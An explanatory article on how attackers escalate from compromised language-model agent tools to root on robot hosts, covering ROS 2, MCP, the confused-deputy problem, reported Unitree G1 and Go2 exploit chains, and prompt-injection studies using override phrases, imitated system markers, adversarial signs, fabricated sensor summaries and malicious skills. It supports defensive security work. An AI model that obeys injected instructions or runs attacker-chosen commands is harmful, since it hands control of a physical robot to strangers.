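# Privilege escalation from compromised language-model agent tools to control of a robot's operating system

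## How a language model comes to command a robot's computer

A language model is an AI system that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Robot builders now use these models to let people command robots in ordinary speech. They wrap the model in an agent, a program in which the model chooses actions and carries them out by calling functions known as tools, such as "drive to this point" or "read this file". Some tools only move the robot. Others run code or change files on the host, which is the robot's onboard computer and its operating system, usually Linux. An attacker who takes control of a tool that runs code may be able to gain full control of the host. Security engineers call this privilege escalation, which means gaining rights that a person or program was not meant to have.

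The attacker's success depends less on the model than on which programs pass a request along and what permissions each program has.

### Accounts and root

Linux runs every program under a user account. Some accounts belong to people, but many exist only to run background programs. Each file has an owner and a set of permissions that determine which accounts may read, change or run it. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks the program's account against those permissions and allows or refuses the request. The result does not depend on who told the program to open the file, or why. A program started by another program normally runs under the same account.

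Root is the Linux account with unrestricted rights over the host, needed for tasks such as installing updates and creating other accounts. The kernel skips nearly all of its checks for root, so a program running as root can read every stored key, replace any other program, install software that starts again after each reboot, and delete the logs of its actions. Privilege escalation means gaining rights that were not granted, as when a weather app ends up running as root. It does not include an administrator using a password to become root, because the administrator is authorized to do so. Escalation can happen when a program already running as root accepts a request it should have refused, or when someone has let an ordinary account change a file that root runs.

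### From the microphone to the wheels

Suppose someone says "go to the kitchen" to a wheeled robot. The robot's builder has created three ordinary accounts on the host, named *voice*, *tools* and *ros*.

A speech-recognition program under the *voice* account turns the sound into text and passes it to the agent, which runs under the same account. *Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA* (Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement for an agent its authors built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The agent sends the text to the model, together with standing instructions from the builder, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model often runs on a provider's servers and has no account on the robot, partly because of its size. A model with 70 billion parameters, even compressed to four bits each, needs 43 gigabytes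 of memory, and the largest consumer graphics cards had 24 when Royce and colleagues wrote.

The model returns a tool call, a piece of structured text containing the name of a tool and the values to give it. Here it might name a navigation tool and give the kitchen's position on the robot's map. The robot doesn't move until another program reads this text and acts on it. The available tools limit what the agent can do. When an operator asked EELS, a snake-like JPL robot, to move toward a rock in the corner of the laboratory, the agent had no tool for locating the rock, so it asked for coordinates.

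On this robot, the agent passes the call to a tool server, a program that executes tool calls with the privileges of its own account, *tools*. The two programs communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tool servers. The server supplies a list of its tools, and the agent sends calls and receives results. From this point on, the kernel checks the permissions of the *tools* account. The person who spoke has no account, so these checks are the same whether that person is the robot's owner or a passer-by.

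Next the tool server has to reach the programs that steer the robot, which use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2). ROS 2 is a set of libraries through which robot programs exchange messages. Despite its name, it is not an operating system and runs on top of Linux like any other software. Roboticists call the communicating parts nodes, and the ROS 2 documentation's *Basic Concepts* calls the network of nodes and their connections the ROS graph. Messages normally travel by the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard with several competing implementations. DDS finds the other nodes, packs the data and delivers it, though a builder can swap in an alternative such as Zenoh, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Different ROS 2 middleware vendors*. Our tool server is not a ROS program, so it goes through rosbridge, a server that lets programs outside ROS send and receive ROS messages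 over a web connection. Rosbridge and all the ROS nodes on this robot run under the *ros* account.

The navigation node receives the kitchen's position, plans a route and publishes a stream of speeds. Another node, the motor driver, converts those speeds into instructions for the wheel motors. TU Delft teaches this division of labor to robotics students in *ROS core concepts*. The motor driver sends its instructions over a cable to the motor controller, the low-level computer or firmware that drives a robot's joints or wheels. In this robot, the controller is a small separate device with no Linux accounts. It acts on any instruction that arrives on the cable, within the limits its maker built in.

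Neither ROS 2 nor MCP requires three accounts, and a robot drives just as well if its builder runs everything under one account or as root. Royce and colleagues discuss prompts, tools and emergency stops at some length but don't assign an account to any step, so whoever installs the software has to choose.

### What the messages can do

ROS nodes can affect one another in four ways, and an attacker who can send ROS messages can use any of them.

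A topic is a named stream of data. A laser scanner publishes distances on one, and every node that subscribes receives them. Speed commands for the wheels are also sent on a topic. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)*, several nodes may publish on the same topic, and communication runs one way. A second program can therefore publish its own speed commands, and an ordinary motor driver will act on those as well.

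A service is a short request with a reply, such as turning on lights, the example in TU Delft's *Services and Actions*. Actions are for longer tasks. They report progress, and the requester can cancel them. "Go to the kitchen" is naturally sent as an action, and the agent in *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sends destinations to the navigation software this way.

A parameter is a setting that belongs to one node, such as the navigation node's top speed. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Parameters*, every node by default offers services that outside programs can use to request changes to its parameters. The node's programmer can, but need not, add a check that rejects bad values.

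Two open-source projects are typical of how builders connect a model to a robot's computer. ROSA, the JPL agent, keeps its tools inside the agent program as Python functions, so they run under the agent's account and there is no separate tool server. Royce and colleagues describe the tools that come with it as being for observation, with physical control left for developers to add, but their list of standard tools includes ones that terminate nodes, set parameters and start processes.

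The ROS MCP Server connects to a robot through rosbridge, without any change to the robot's code. It lets any MCP-compatible agent publish and subscribe to topics, call services and actions, and set parameters. In one demonstration, Google's Gemini uses it to get a robot to take a Coke from the fridge and go to the living room. As of version 3.1.2, from September 2026, its developers list "permissions" among the features they would like volunteers to contribute.

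### Tools, graph and root

People use the term "hacked robot" for several different conditions: an attacker may control the agent's tools, control the ROS graph, or have root access on the host.

An attacker who controls the agent's tools decides which tools the agent calls and with what values. One way to gain this control is prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies text, speech or imagery that the model treats as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives the builder's instructions and outside content together. In ROSA, the agent combines the builder's instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation into one query, then adds the result of each tool call so that the model can decide what to do next. If a tool describes what the camera sees, the query can also include the words on a poster. The builder may tell the model to ignore injected instructions, but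 Royce and colleagues found that the builder's instructions work more as heuristics than as firm rules. An attacker might also bypass the model and break into the agent program or the tool server directly.

What the attacker can do depends on the agent's tools. If the only tool is "drive to this point", they can send the robot to the wrong room, or perhaps down the stairs, but they can't read a file. If a tool runs code, they can do whatever the tool server's account allows on the host, and if that account is root, they don't need to escalate privileges any further.

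The tool server may not be on the robot. In hieutachi's *rosbridge-mcp*, another open-source connector, it runs on the user's machine with the agent and reaches the robot over the network. An attacker who breaks into the server gains rights on the user's machine, plus whatever access to the robot rosbridge allows.

An attacker who controls the ROS graph can send and receive the robot's internal messages. They can publish speeds, watch the camera, cancel a journey or try to raise the speed limit, and they may not need the agent for any of this. The ROS 2 documentation's *Discovery* and *ROS 2 Security* describe defaults under which a node announces itself to others on the same network and ROS domain, and the security features that could restrict access are switched off. A stranger's laptop on the robot's Wi-Fi may therefore be able to join the graph. Sending ROS messages doesn't give the attacker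 an account on the host, however. It leads to root only if some node will run code or load files on request and has sufficient privileges.

An attacker who controls the tools of a general-purpose connector like the ROS MCP Server has nearly full control of the ROS graph, because the tools can send almost any ROS message that rosbridge will carry. A single narrow navigation tool would not give the attacker that much control.

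Root access to the host gives an attacker the most control. An attacker with root can stop any node on that computer and start an altered copy, read the credentials nodes use to authenticate to each other, and rewrite the agent's instructions or its tool server. Root therefore usually includes control of whatever parts of the ROS graph and the agent's tools run on that host. But the attacker still can't change a model on someone else's servers, or override a motor controller that enforces its own speed limit or an emergency stop wired straight to the motor power.

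Danger alone is a poor basis for ranking these, because an attacker may be able to hurt someone without root, just by sending a stream of speeds on the right topic. Root matters because it lets the attacker stay after a reboot, steal keys, and switch off any safeguard that is itself a program on the host. The next section covers how far tool control has led on commercial humanoids.

### The confused deputy

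An attacker can benefit from root privileges without logging in as root if a program with those privileges uses them on the attacker's behalf. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), in which Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file for its debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the language, so it let the compiler write files in the compiler's home directory, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. One day a user named the billing file for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

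The compiler had permission to access that file, but the user did not. The compiler had no way to indicate to the operating system that it was acting for the user on this occasion. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having some authority from its user and some of its own, with no way to keep the two apart.

A robot's tool server can be in the same position. It might run as root because one of its tools changes the Wi-Fi settings, while another tool reads log files for diagnosis. A visitor with no account on the robot could then get the model to call the log reader on a file that isn't a log. The kernel would allow the read because the request comes from a process running as root. This is privilege escalation, even though no software has crashed and every permission check has worked as designed.

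The robot's case is arguably worse than Tymshare's because it involves two deputies in a row. The model acts for the owner and can mistake a stranger's words for the owner's, and the tool server then acts for the model. Each message in ROSA's conversation record has the role "user", "assistant" or "system", but that label alone would not distinguish an owner's transcribed speech from a visitor's. Royce and colleagues accept that ROSA can't filter out malicious instructions by itself, and suggest stronger user authentication as future work.

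Hardy thought that having the compiler check the file name would not have been a good solution. Users sometimes had good reason to write into other directories, the billing file was not the only sensitive one, and somebody would have had to update the check whenever a new file appeared. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state whose authority it was using for each request. That would have stopped the overwriting, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output. A log reader built this way would hold a capability only for the logs, so the file name supplied by the model would matter little.

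Hardy also points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong later, when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. The robot's log reader could become unsafe in the same way. It is fairly harmless under an ordinary account with access to little besides the logs, but not if someone restarts the tool server as root to get the Wi-Fi tool to work.

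## Escalations shown on commercial robots

Security researchers have publicly shown two ways to gain root access to the host of the G1, a commercial humanoid robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, through its AI features. In 2025, a team from the security research firm DARKNAVY gained root access by speaking to the robot. In 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme did so by attacking the program that serves the robot's AI model, without involving the model itself.

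The G1 isn't necessarily the weakest robot on the market. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Other makers' robots have probably had less scrutiny and may be no more secure. Qiao (2025) reports in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* that DARKNAVY took control of a four-legged robot from Deep Robotics in an hour.

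### DARKNAVY's single sentence

DARKNAVY showed its attack at GEEKCon, a Shanghai competition for security researchers, in autumn 2025. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai gave a spoken command to a Unitree humanoid priced at around 100,000 yuan ($14,200). The command exploited a flaw in the robot's built-in agent and gave them control. They then used that robot to infect other robots.

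The team gave a fuller account at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress (39C3) in Hamburg on 28 December 2025. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the abstract of their talk, Qu, Xu and Xiao write that one spoken or typed sentence was enough to "jailbreak" the onboard agent, or get it to ignore its restrictions, and that they then ran code as root. According to *39C3*, heise online's report on the talk, the G1 uses ChatGPT's language model to turn voice commands into actions, and the researchers induced it to execute system commands with root privileges. They obtained a root shell, a session in which every command the attacker types runs as root, and could intercept the video from the robot's head camera.

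Neither Qu and colleagues' abstract nor heise online identifies the tool or service that ran the commands. Both report that the attack gained root access, which could have happened in two ways. The agent may have had a tool that ran commands on a server already running as root. In that case the sentence alone would have been enough, and running the server under an ordinary account would have denied the attacker root at that step. Alternatively, the commands may have started under an ordinary account and the team then used another flaw to reach root, which would mean the G1 has a further fault between the agent and root.

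The team also found a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service. Qu and colleagues write that combining it with the agent attack gave them a path to complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the Internet. An attacker would no longer have to be within earshot. The researchers told their Hamburg audience that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s, but heise online describes a botnet of thousands of robots (a network of hijacked machines controlled by one attacker) only as a theoretical possibility.

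All of this evidence comes from DARKNAVY. The team showed its work to audiences of other security researchers, which adds some credibility. But the abstract does not give the number of robots tested or a CVE number (the identifier for a known flaw in public catalogs), and heise online mentions no outside team that has repeated the attack.

It is also unknown whether Unitree has fixed the agent. heise online reports that the company said it can close a hole in the G1's unencrypted radio remote control only in the next generation of hardware, but that reply was not about the agent.

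### Laflamme's route around the model

The G1's host runs many programs besides the agent. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), an assessment of the robot by Alias Robotics and two outside researchers, reports 26 background services under one supervising program. One of them, the AI chat service chat_go, keeps a connection open to an outside server without verifying that server's identity. The connection can carry conversation transcripts and control messages.

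Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) reports that Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and disclosed his results on 27 August 2026. One of the vulnerabilities he found, CVE-2026-76639, allows an attack through chat_go. The security company VulnCheck divides it into three weaknesses in *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal*. EDU is the G1 version Laflamme tested, and RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running one's own code on someone else's computer.

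One weakness is a bridge that forwards messages from a web connection to the robot's internal DDS network without checking who sent them. Anyone who can reach the robot over the local network can therefore send it internal messages. Another is an encryption key stored in a file that every account on the host can read. The last is in chat_go, which lets users upload "knowledge" files for the chatbot and barely checks the file names. A name can point outside the upload folder, so the sender can choose where on the host to save the file.

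The file upload gives an attacker root access only because of another program, bashrunner, which runs scripts from a particular folder as root without checking them. Once chat_go has put the attacker's file in that folder, bashrunner runs it. Paganini counts five messages in the whole attack, and no step requires authentication.

It isn't clear how much the key contributes to the attack. VulnCheck includes it in the chain but doesn't explain how an attacker with no account on the robot would read the file. Paganini doesn't mention a key when he describes the same attack over a cable, but he does report that the key unlocks part of the G1's wireless communication, so perhaps it matters mostly to an attacker who isn't connected by cable.

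bashrunner is a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, and chat_go is arguably one too. According to Paganini, the upload flaw lets an attacker write a file anywhere on the file system. On Linux that normally takes root, so chat_go was probably running as root itself, with far more rights than a conversation requires. This might also explain how DARKNAVY's sentence got as far as it did, but it's a guess, since Qu and colleagues don't mention chat_go in their abstract.

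The Russian security magazine Xakep reports that Laflamme reproduced his attacks on four robots running firmware (built-in software) versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. The attacks gave him root access to what Unitree calls the Locomotion PC, the computer that controls the camera, speaker and motors. Laflamme warns that an attacker could use this access to disable collision detection on a machine weighing about 90 pounds.

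Unitree evidently accepted the finding, since Paganini reports that the company worked through verification with Laflamme and paid him $1,000 for the chat_go attack. The official records add little independent confirmation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10, but its description matches VulnCheck's word for word, and VulnCheck credits Laflamme. The press coverage also traces back to him. No one other than Unitree is on record as having tested the attack independently.

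DARKNAVY and Laflamme both reached root, but their attacks call for different repairs. DARKNAVY got the model to select a harmful action, so a model that ignored every malicious instruction would have stopped the attack. It would not have stopped Laflamme, who sent messages and a file directly to the programs around the model. Tighter permissions could have helped against both. If chat_go had run under an account that couldn't write to bashrunner's folder, Laflamme's file would never have reached bashrunner. DARKNAVY's commands, run under the same account, would have had only its limited rights, at least until the team found another way to gain higher privileges.

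### Root without a language model

Unitree's robots have also had flaws that give an attacker root access without involving a language model. The best known is UniPwn (CVE-2025-35027), which Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025. Owners use Bluetooth to send a new robot the name and password of their Wi-Fi network. The robot expects this information to be encrypted, but Unitree had built the same keys into all the affected robots, and Makris had already published them. The robot decrypts the text and passes it, without checking it, to a script that runs as root, so an attacker can send a command in place of a password. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2 as affected.

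Makris and Finisterre published a demonstration that only reboots the robot, but they warned that an infected robot could find and infect others in Bluetooth range.

The wider Alias Robotics assessment of the G1, which Makris and Finisterre co-wrote, is mixed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the robot's security architecture the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics, citing its encrypted configuration files and several layers of defense. In comparing it with the industry average, they also credit it with having no hardcoded secrets, which can't be right if every unit shares the Bluetooth keys they describe in the same paper. They found that the robot sends data on its battery, joints and running services to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner. They suspect it could send sound and video too, but couldn't confirm this from their ten-minute recording.

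In another test, researchers installed an AI hacking agent on the G1's computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's cloud servers, but the researchers didn't carry them out. The test illustrates how root access also gives an attacker a computer that other systems already trust. Alias Robotics makes the agent, so the paper's closing recommendation to use such agents as a defense deserves some caution.

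Laflamme's other G1 attack, CVE-2026-76640, also starts over Bluetooth. Any nearby device could request an encrypted copy of the robot's key, and Unitree's cloud service would decrypt it for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. The key gave Laflamme access to the robot's Wi-Fi settings. The program that handles these settings reserves a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but doesn't check that the data fits. He sent too much, which overwrote neighboring memory and made the program run his command as root. He also got one compromised G1 to attack another automatically, but tested this on only two robots in the same room.

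Laflamme's Bluetooth attack also used the flaw in chat_go, the AI chat service. Linux places programs at random addresses in memory, which makes this kind of overwriting unreliable. He used the chat_go flaw to find out where the Bluetooth program was, and the attack then worked. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) calls his two chains independent, which is true of the underlying flaws but not of the Bluetooth attack as he demonstrated it.

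Owners of the Go2 can write small programs in a phone app and send them to the robot. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) describes CVE-2026-27510, a flaw also credited to Laflamme. The robot runs these programs as root without checking their contents or whether someone has altered them. An attacker with access to the owner's phone could change a stored program. Owners can also share programs through a marketplace in the app, so a malicious one could run on the robot of anyone who imports and starts it. This flaw is similar to that of an agent with a code-running tool on a server that runs as root, except that the code comes from a person. A related Go2 flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), is in the robot's message network.

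### What Unitree has fixed

Reports differ on whether Unitree has fixed UniPwn. On 29 September 2025, Unitree announced that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* says the company had released no patches. Exploit Intel's *Andreas Makris*, a page listing that researcher's published exploits, lists G1 firmware below 1.4.4 as affected, which implies that 1.4.4 contains a fix. These statements could all have been true at different times. A G1 owner who installed 1.4.5 to avoid UniPwn would still have been exposed to a new root flaw that Laflamme found in the same Wi-Fi setup on that version.

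The only repair for Laflamme's two attacks that several reports agree on is a change to Unitree's cloud service. In July 2026, the service began checking that an account owns a robot before releasing the robot's key. This closed the easiest way into a stranger's G1 over Bluetooth. According to Xakep, an attacker now needs access to an account linked to that robot or a key obtained earlier. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) is out of date on this point, since it still describes the attack as needing no credentials.

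The cloud repair doesn't remove the faults on the robot itself. Xakep reports that Unitree has prepared patches for most of what Laflamme found, but hasn't announced whether any public firmware includes them. The Hacker News could not verify a fixed release for either flaw. The official records list firmware "through 1.5.2" as vulnerable, but 1.5.2 is only the last version Laflamme tested, so later versions may also be vulnerable. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* says it isn't known whether other Unitree models have the same flaws. For the Go2's CVE-2026-27510, Positive Technologies recommends avoiding programs from untrusted sources, restricting access to the phone, and, until a patch is available, disabling the component that runs the programs.

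Unitree seems to have become easier to deal with. Makris and Finisterre went public in 2025 after the company stopped answering them, and DARKNAVY told an audience in Hamburg that Unitree had only begun to build a security team that year. A year later, Laflamme called his dealings with the company close to ideal.

None of the official records on these flaws reports an attack on an owner's robot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) rates exploitation of UniPwn as proof of concept. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) notes that CVE-2026-76640 is not in KEV, the US government's catalog of flaws attackers are known to have used.

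### How much risk the agent adds

The UniPwn exploit used a Bluetooth flaw to gain root access on four kinds of Unitree robot without a language model. Removing the agent from one of these robots would not stop a nearby attacker from taking it over if the flaw were unpatched.

The agent increases the number of people who could carry out such an attack. Laflamme's Bluetooth attack took months of work, a decompiled phone app and careful manipulation of memory. Someone also has to discover a sentence like DARKNAVY's, but after that anyone who can repeat it may be able to use it without equipment. A typed sentence can also be sent remotely. In DARKNAVY's account, the agent made it possible to get root access on the robot through a flaw in Unitree's cloud service.

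Adding an agent to a robot also adds other software. The G1 has an upload function for "knowledge" files only because its chatbot uses them. Laflamme used that function as one route to root access, and then to help complete a second. Safety reviewers who considered only what people might say to the robot would have missed both routes.

If Unitree fixes the conventional flaws, the agent will account for more of the remaining risk. A programmer can fix the flaw in the Wi-Fi program by making it check the length of its input, but there is no comparable fix for a model that may treat a stranger's sentence as an order, because the builder's instructions work only as heuristics. On a robot with good security elsewhere, talking to the agent could become the easiest way to gain root access, unless the agent's tools lack the necessary privileges.

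For now, Mayoral-Vilches advises Unitree owners to keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth. That should help against UniPwn and both of Laflamme's attacks. A visitor could still talk to the robot, but a G1 that can't reach ChatGPT's model presumably can't act on what the visitor says.

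## Finding the inputs that can steer the agent

DARKNAVY steered the G1's agent with one spoken sentence. An agent on a robot may also read signs, sensor reports, web pages and messages from other robots, and anyone who can write one of these may be able to influence which tools the agent calls. A builder needs a list of these channels before deciding what to let the tools do.

The easiest place to start is the query that the agent sends to the model. A builder can record complete queries while the robot does a few typical jobs, then check who could have supplied each piece of text or imagery. The standing instructions come from the builder, but a tool that lists nearby Wi-Fi networks returns names that strangers chose.

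Recordings will miss rarely used tools, and they don't show how the model was trained. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on robots into twelve entry points, which make a useful checklist for these gaps. It classifies each attack by the first thing the attacker corrupts. If a poster makes a robot drive into a wall, the entry point is the poster, not the motor driver.

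Liu and colleagues surveyed 58 attack studies, of which 29 involve cameras and other sensors and only two involve memory or retrieved documents. They warn that these counts measure researchers' attention, not risk. A channel that could steer the agent belongs on the list of inputs even if nobody has published an attack on it.

### Why the model confuses data with instructions

As in ROSA, outside content reaches the model in the same query as the builder's instructions, with labels to tell them apart. Developers train models to give some parts of the query priority over others, but this training doesn't always work. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can put imitation labels inside a web page so that the model mistakes part of the page for a message from the user.

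A robot should also act on some text its owner didn't write. For example, a wet-floor sign should change its route. Liu and colleagues treat this as a question of authority: the sign shouldn't be able to replace the owner's goal, even if the camera works perfectly and the wording is harmless. A filter for malicious wording can't determine whether a sign has that authority.

Some robots also cannot ignore strangers. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, point out that a home device could accept instructions only from household members, but a self-driving car has to respond to unfamiliar road workers. A later section on tools and permission checks covers some agent designs that limit the damage from injected instructions.

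### Wrong movements and running code

Attacks in robot experiments often succeed close to 100% of the time, but success nearly always means that the robot made or planned a wrong movement, not that the attacker ran code on the host.

In the robot experiments described in detail below, the model could only choose a movement, a target or a household action, and other software turned that choice into motion. Even an attacker with complete control of the model's answers couldn't have read a file, so these experiments couldn't have produced root access.

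They show that content from a particular channel can change a tool call. But the success rates may not apply to an agent with a tool that runs code, since a model that accepts a new destination might refuse to run a suspicious command.

### Speech

Speech reaches the model as a transcript, but the early research did not test spoken input. In 2024, Robey and colleagues published RoboPAIR, a program that automatically searches for prompts that get a robot's language model to carry out harmful physical actions. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) reports that RoboPAIR succeeded every time, but on samples of only five, and that it gave its prompts directly to the model. RoboPAIR's results concern the robot's motion, not control of its operating system.

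Dorzhiev tested attacks in which the injected text arrives through the robot's sensors, using a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. The robot's ROS 2 software passed text from the surroundings to a language model, which replied with a destination, and fixed code converted the reply into speed commands. An attack succeeded if the robot headed for the attacker's destination instead of the intended one.

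Dorzhiev tested three kinds of injected text 100 times each on five models. One openly told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The other two imitated the structure of a query, one with a line formatted like a system message and the other with markers like those that separate the parts of a conversation.

| Model (parameters) | Open override | Imitated system message | Imitated markers |
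|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B (8 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B (about 4 billion) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two models rejected the open override every time but followed both kinds of imitation every time. Dorzhiev suspects that their training taught them to resist certain phrases, but didn't test this. If so, they had learned how attacks are usually worded rather than which sources to obey. The larger models were no safer than the smaller ones, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of size because it included only one model of each size and the models came from several makers.

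The 100 runs provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would, because Dorzhiev set the models to choose their most likely answer and most runs repeated the one before. The evidence for each model amounts to roughly three wordings. The runs behind the 61% success rate were an exception. The same attack had succeeded every time in a sample of five, and Dorzhiev uses the difference to argue for larger samples. But 15% of those 100 runs timed out and counted as failures. The model followed the attacker in about 72% of the rest.

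For the speech test, Dorzhiev turned the three texts into synthetic audio and transcribed it with Whisper, a speech-recognition model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then received each transcript 30 times, and the attack succeeded in 89 of 90 runs, with one timeout. Whisper's transcript of one text had a word error rate of 92%, but DeepSeek still picked out the attacker's destination. Builders therefore can't rely on transcription to remove an injection. It is less clear how well the attack would work if someone shouted the text across a noisy room, because Dorzhiev transcribed each clean recording only once and reused the transcript.

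Dorzhiev also tried a filter that combined fixed rules with a second language model. It blocked all three original texts and none of 20 harmless commands, but 58 of 570 disguised attempts got past it and changed the robot's destination. All of these results are about motion in simulation.

### Text in the camera's view

Character-recognition software can extract written text from an image and pass it to the model. If the model accepts images, it can also receive the text as part of a picture. Dorzhiev tested the character-recognition software on five generated images, and it recovered the text from all of them, including a blurred one.

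Burbano and colleagues tested the second route on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the smaller InternVL2.5. They used a program to search for combinations of wording and color that would work from many viewpoints, then printed the best ones as signs.

In a physical test, Burbano and colleagues used a small robotic car with another vehicle parked in its path, so the correct decision was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly chose to drive forward about 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a sign on the parked vehicle and 93% with a sign nearby. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17% to 54% and 42%, respectively. They don't report the number of trials for the car. They describe taking photographs under different conditions and checking the model's command, so the percentages are probably rates of wrong decisions rather than collisions.

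The model's explanations may reveal more than the rates. In one case, GPT-4o's output described the vehicle ahead and the danger of hitting it, but still directed the car forward, citing the sign as evidence that this was safe.

Burbano and colleagues simulated an emergency landing in which a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until they put a sign on the other one, and then it landed among the debris in 92% of runs. In tests on still images, GPT-4o made the attacker's choice in 73% of cases for landing sites, 82% for road scenes and 92% for a police search for a patrol car. It did so about as often on images that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs.

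A handwritten sign would probably do worse. In the landing images, well-chosen words in plain colors fooled GPT-4o only about a quarter of the time, and poorly chosen words in carefully chosen colors fooled it 6% of the time. Burbano and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the builder's instructions to the model. But signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in their examples, so people nearby may not notice anything wrong.

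All the tests ended in a wrong driving, landing or tracking decision. Burbano and colleagues suggest that a sign might also get a drone to delete its owner's account, but they didn't test this, and it would require a very different tool.

### Sensor readings and status messages

Numeric sensor data can steer the robot, even though a distance measurement can't contain an order. An agent usually converts such data into a description before giving it to the model, and a false description can steer the robot without containing any instruction.

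Dorzhiev demonstrated this with fabricated laser scanner readings. One ROS 2 node summarized which directions around the robot were clear or blocked, and another inserted the summary into the model's standing instructions. In all 90 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash turned or stopped as the attacker intended. The filter made no difference because it checked only user messages.

Most of this was the fault of the software around the model, which accepted the readings without comparing them with another sensor or with what the robot had measured a moment earlier. The model's response was mostly reasonable, because a robot should turn when it receives a report of an obstacle straight ahead.

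The attacker also needs access to the robot's ROS 2 network. Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with that access could publish speed commands directly. False readings are harder to detect, though, because in the logs the robot appears to react sensibly to obstacles. This experiment also affected the robot's motion.

Status messages that contain free text deserve a closer look. A battery level is a number, but a node can put almost any wording into an error message or a text parameter. If an agent reads the robot's logs to diagnose faults, every program that writes to those logs is a possible source of instructions. So is any outsider whose input gets copied into them, for example when a program logs the name of a file it couldn't open.

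### Documents, memory and other robots

When an agent looks something up, the tool returns the page as a result, which is included with the owner's request in the next query. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarize a web page that contains hidden instructions. If the model follows those instructions, they replace the original task and affect every later step. A robot could encounter the same problem in a maintenance manual or a delivery note.

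Memory makes the effect last longer. An agent may save a summary of what it read and retrieve it weeks later, when the page is gone and the text looks like the agent's own experience. "Memory" is therefore too vague an entry on the list of channels, and the builder has to trace each kind of memory to the conversations, documents and sensor reports it came from.

Messages from other robots can also make it hard to tell where an instruction originated. If a delivery robot reads a malicious poster and passes the text to a cleaning robot, the cleaning robot can verify that the message came from a trusted machine and still follow a stranger's instructions. Liu and colleagues cite work that combines text in the environment with spread between robots, but they consider trust between robots one of the less explored areas.

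### Skills and tool descriptions

A skill is a package that teaches an agent a new task. It contains a short description, written instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent uses the description to decide when the skill applies, then gives the instructions to the model. The model is supposed to follow these instructions even though they come from a third party, so perfectly separating data from instructions would not protect it against a malicious skill.

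Most of the evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on users' own computers and can use their files and command line. According to Wang and colleagues, Cisco reported that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. That figure very likely comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which covers 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces.

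That study used automated detection on the full collection, so the 26% presumably counts skills that a scanner flagged, whether or not anyone had proved them exploitable. A vulnerability can also be unintentional. Only 11.5% of the skills included scripts. The rest consisted entirely of instructions, so a conventional malware scanner, which looks for harmful code, would find little to examine in them.

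Deliberately malicious skills are a separate problem. In early 2026, attackers uploaded many of them to ClawHub, the OpenClaw marketplace, in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that publishing a skill required one instruction file and an account more than a week old.

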